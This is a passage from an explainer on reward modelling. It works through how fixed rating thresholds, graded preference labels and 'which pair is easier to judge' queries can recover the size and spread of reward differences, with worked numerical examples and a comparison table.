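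Now place the standard for "acceptable" at 0 and the standard for "excellent" at 2. Suppose 84% of judgments call A acceptable and 50% call it excellent. On the normal curve, 84% means that the mean lies one spread above the standard, and 50% means that it lies exactly at the standard. The two standards are therefore one spread apart, so the spread is 2 and the mean is 2. If 84% of judgments call B acceptable and 16% call it excellent, its mean is one spread above 0 and one spread below 2, so both its mean and its spread are 1. In general, if q₁ and q₂ are the shares that pass the standards τ₁ and τ₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the points where the normal curve reaches those shares, then

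spread = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and mean = τ₁ + spread × z₁.

This closely resembles the one-bit sensor with a fixed threshold, which recovered the length of a signal because the threshold was a known quantity in the same units. One threshold was enough there because the engineer knew that the projections averaged zero, but here the mean is also unknown, so the analyst needs two. Unlike uniform dither, two fixed thresholds work only if the analyst knows the shape of the distribution. They can't show whether she has the shape wrong, though a third threshold would provide a check.

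The thresholds also have to be well placed. With 100 separate judgments at each threshold, the estimated spread of A has a standard error of about 0.4. If the threshold for "excellent" were at 0.2 instead of 2, z₁ − z₂ would be 0.1 with a standard error of 0.2, and the estimate would be too imprecise to be useful. If the thresholds were at 10 and 12, A would pass the lower one only about three times in 100,000. Fang and colleagues describe both problems in general terms.

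Knowing the spread can change which answer to prefer. A has the higher mean, but a developer who wants to avoid answers that some people strongly dislike might compare the level each answer exceeds in 90% of judgments. B is the safer choice by this measure, at −0.3 compared with −0.6 for A. When Fang and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several answers, cautious scores like these gave better results.

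Anchors also make rewards comparable across prompts, which ordinary comparisons don't. If a poem and a proof have the same spread and the poem passes both standards more often, the poem has the higher reward. This assumes that "acceptable" means the same thing for poems and proofs, and to all raters. If one prompt makes people one unit stricter, every answer to it appears one unit worse. Anchors also require extra judgments of single answers, which the usual preference datasets don't contain.

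For their language-model experiments, Fang and colleagues got these judgments from models rather than people. They had another reward model or a DeepSeek model score each answer, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. With labels from MultiPref and anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% for Bradley–Terry to 80.4%, but on PPE-P, another benchmark, it fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. A model that predicted means and spreads without anchors reached 73.2% on RewardBench.

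These results don't show that two thresholds measured human disagreement. Only the model with anchors learned from a capable judge's opinion of every answer, so some of the improvement probably comes from the judge's knowledge. A fixed score also passes a threshold either always or never, so on its own it can't show how much people differ over that answer. The simulations are better evidence for the theorem, because each anchor label came from a random draw around the true mean and the method recovered both the means and the spreads.

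### Graded answers

Many datasets already contain a measure of preference strength that is easier to collect. In Nvidia's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, raters give a score whose sign shows which answer is better and whose size shows by how much. We can treat each grade as an interval on the scale of momentary reward gaps. The boundary between two adjacent grades is then another fixed threshold, but on the gap between two answers' rewards rather than on a single answer's reward.

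Suppose a rater says "much better" whenever she perceives a gap of more than 5 noise units between two answers. If the true gap is 6 units, she prefers the better answer 99.75% of the time, and estimating the gap to within 0.1 units from those preferences alone takes 40,500 labels. She says "much better" 73% of the time, and estimating the gap from how often she says it takes about 510 labels for the same precision.

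The analyst can estimate the boundary from other pairs. At a gap of 3, the rater prefers the better answer 95% of the time and calls it much better 12% of the time. The log odds of these shares are 3 and −2, and the difference, 5, is the boundary. This difference should be the same for every pair, so the analyst can test the model if she has repeated grades.

Developers have mostly used grades in simpler ways, which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, criticize for having no model of how people choose a grade:

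- For Llama 2, Meta tried subtracting a margin from the predicted gap before computing the Bradley–Terry penalty. The margin ran from 0 for the weakest preference to 3 for the strongest, so a strong preference needs a gap of 3 to get the penalty that a weak one gets at 0.
- The developers of HelpSteer2 multiplied the penalty by 1, 2 or 3. This is like counting a strong preference three times, which gives it more influence but doesn't ask for a larger gap. If raters reject an invented citation in 900 of 1,000 pairs and every label has triple weight, the fitted gap is still 2.2.
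- Another group replaced the grades with probabilities from 65% to 95%. These correspond to gaps of 0.6 and 2.9, so the developers decided in advance that the strongest preference was worth almost five times the weakest.

Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries together with the reward model. On held-out data, the predicted grade was within one level of the rater's about 85% of the time, and the method matched or beat the simpler ones on tests of chat, reasoning and safety. However, they prove that if a reward model can place every training example in the right interval, training without a penalty on large values has no finite solution, because multiplying all the rewards and boundaries by ten makes the recorded grades even more probable. Developers therefore need such a penalty, which also helps determine the unit of reward, as it does when each pair has a single ordinary label.

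Grades take little extra effort, but as with the dollar values in the last section, raters need to use the scale the same way on every topic. Suppose they reserve "much better" for gaps above 5 on medical questions but use it for gaps above 1 on small talk. If one reply to a greeting is 2 units better than another, it then gets that grade 73% of the time, and an analyst who assumes the boundary is 5 everywhere estimates the gap at 6. Raters also apply grades inconsistently. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked MultiPref's comparisons by whether raters called the preference clear or slight, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

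### Which pair is easier to judge

In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use distinguishability queries instead of grades. In each query, the rater sees two pairs of clips of a robot or other system at work, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then picks the better clip in that pair only. If ease depends on the size of the reward gap between the clips, the answer shows which pair has the larger gap, and the rater has no scale to interpret.

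The rater has to watch four clips and gives one of four possible answers, which provides at most two bits. Ordinary labels on both pairs would also provide at most two bits, so the query doesn't raise the maximum. It replaces the label on the harder pair, which would probably have been noisy, with information about size. Feng and colleagues report that their system learned faster than earlier methods, particularly on classical control tasks, and that people found the questions easier.

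Some evidence suggests that larger differences are easier to judge when people know what to look for. In an experiment in *DAPPER* (2025), people compared robot behaviors by how close they came to a stated target. They called about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, and none once the difference was large enough. But with language-model answers, a spelling error can be easier to notice than dangerous medical advice. A rater who chooses the pair with the spelling error as the easier one to judge would then teach the reward model that spelling matters more. Response times have the same weakness, because people also react quickly to differences that are obvious but trivial.

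When larger reward gaps are easier to judge, asking a rater which of two pairs is easier can settle a decision that no number of errorless labels could. In the earlier choice between a safe and a risky action, the risky action was worth taking at even odds only if the win was further above the safe outcome than the loss was below it. The rater only has to say whether it is easier to compare the win with the safe outcome or the loss with the safe outcome. The next table compares ways of telling a win of 9 from a win of 11 with 99% reliability, when the loss is −10 and the noise scale is 1. The last two rows assume that people judge whether one gap is larger than another, or larger than 10, with that same noise.

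| What the rater provides | Judgments needed | What the analyst has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A choice between the win and the safe outcome | 106,000 | The noise scale |
| The same choice and its decision time | 110 | The noise scale, the barrier and the time spent reading |
| Whether the win is more than 10 units better than the safe outcome | 23 | That the rater's unit is the analyst's |
| Which is easier to judge, win against safe or safe against loss | 23 | That ease depends only on the gap |

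If comparing gaps is twice as noisy as comparing outcomes, the last two figures rise to about 90. The figure for timed choices is more sensitive to errors in the assumed reading time. If a tie takes two seconds to decide, a win of 9 takes 0.44 seconds on average and a win of 11 takes 0.36, so an error of 0.04 seconds is enough to make the two cases indistinguishable.
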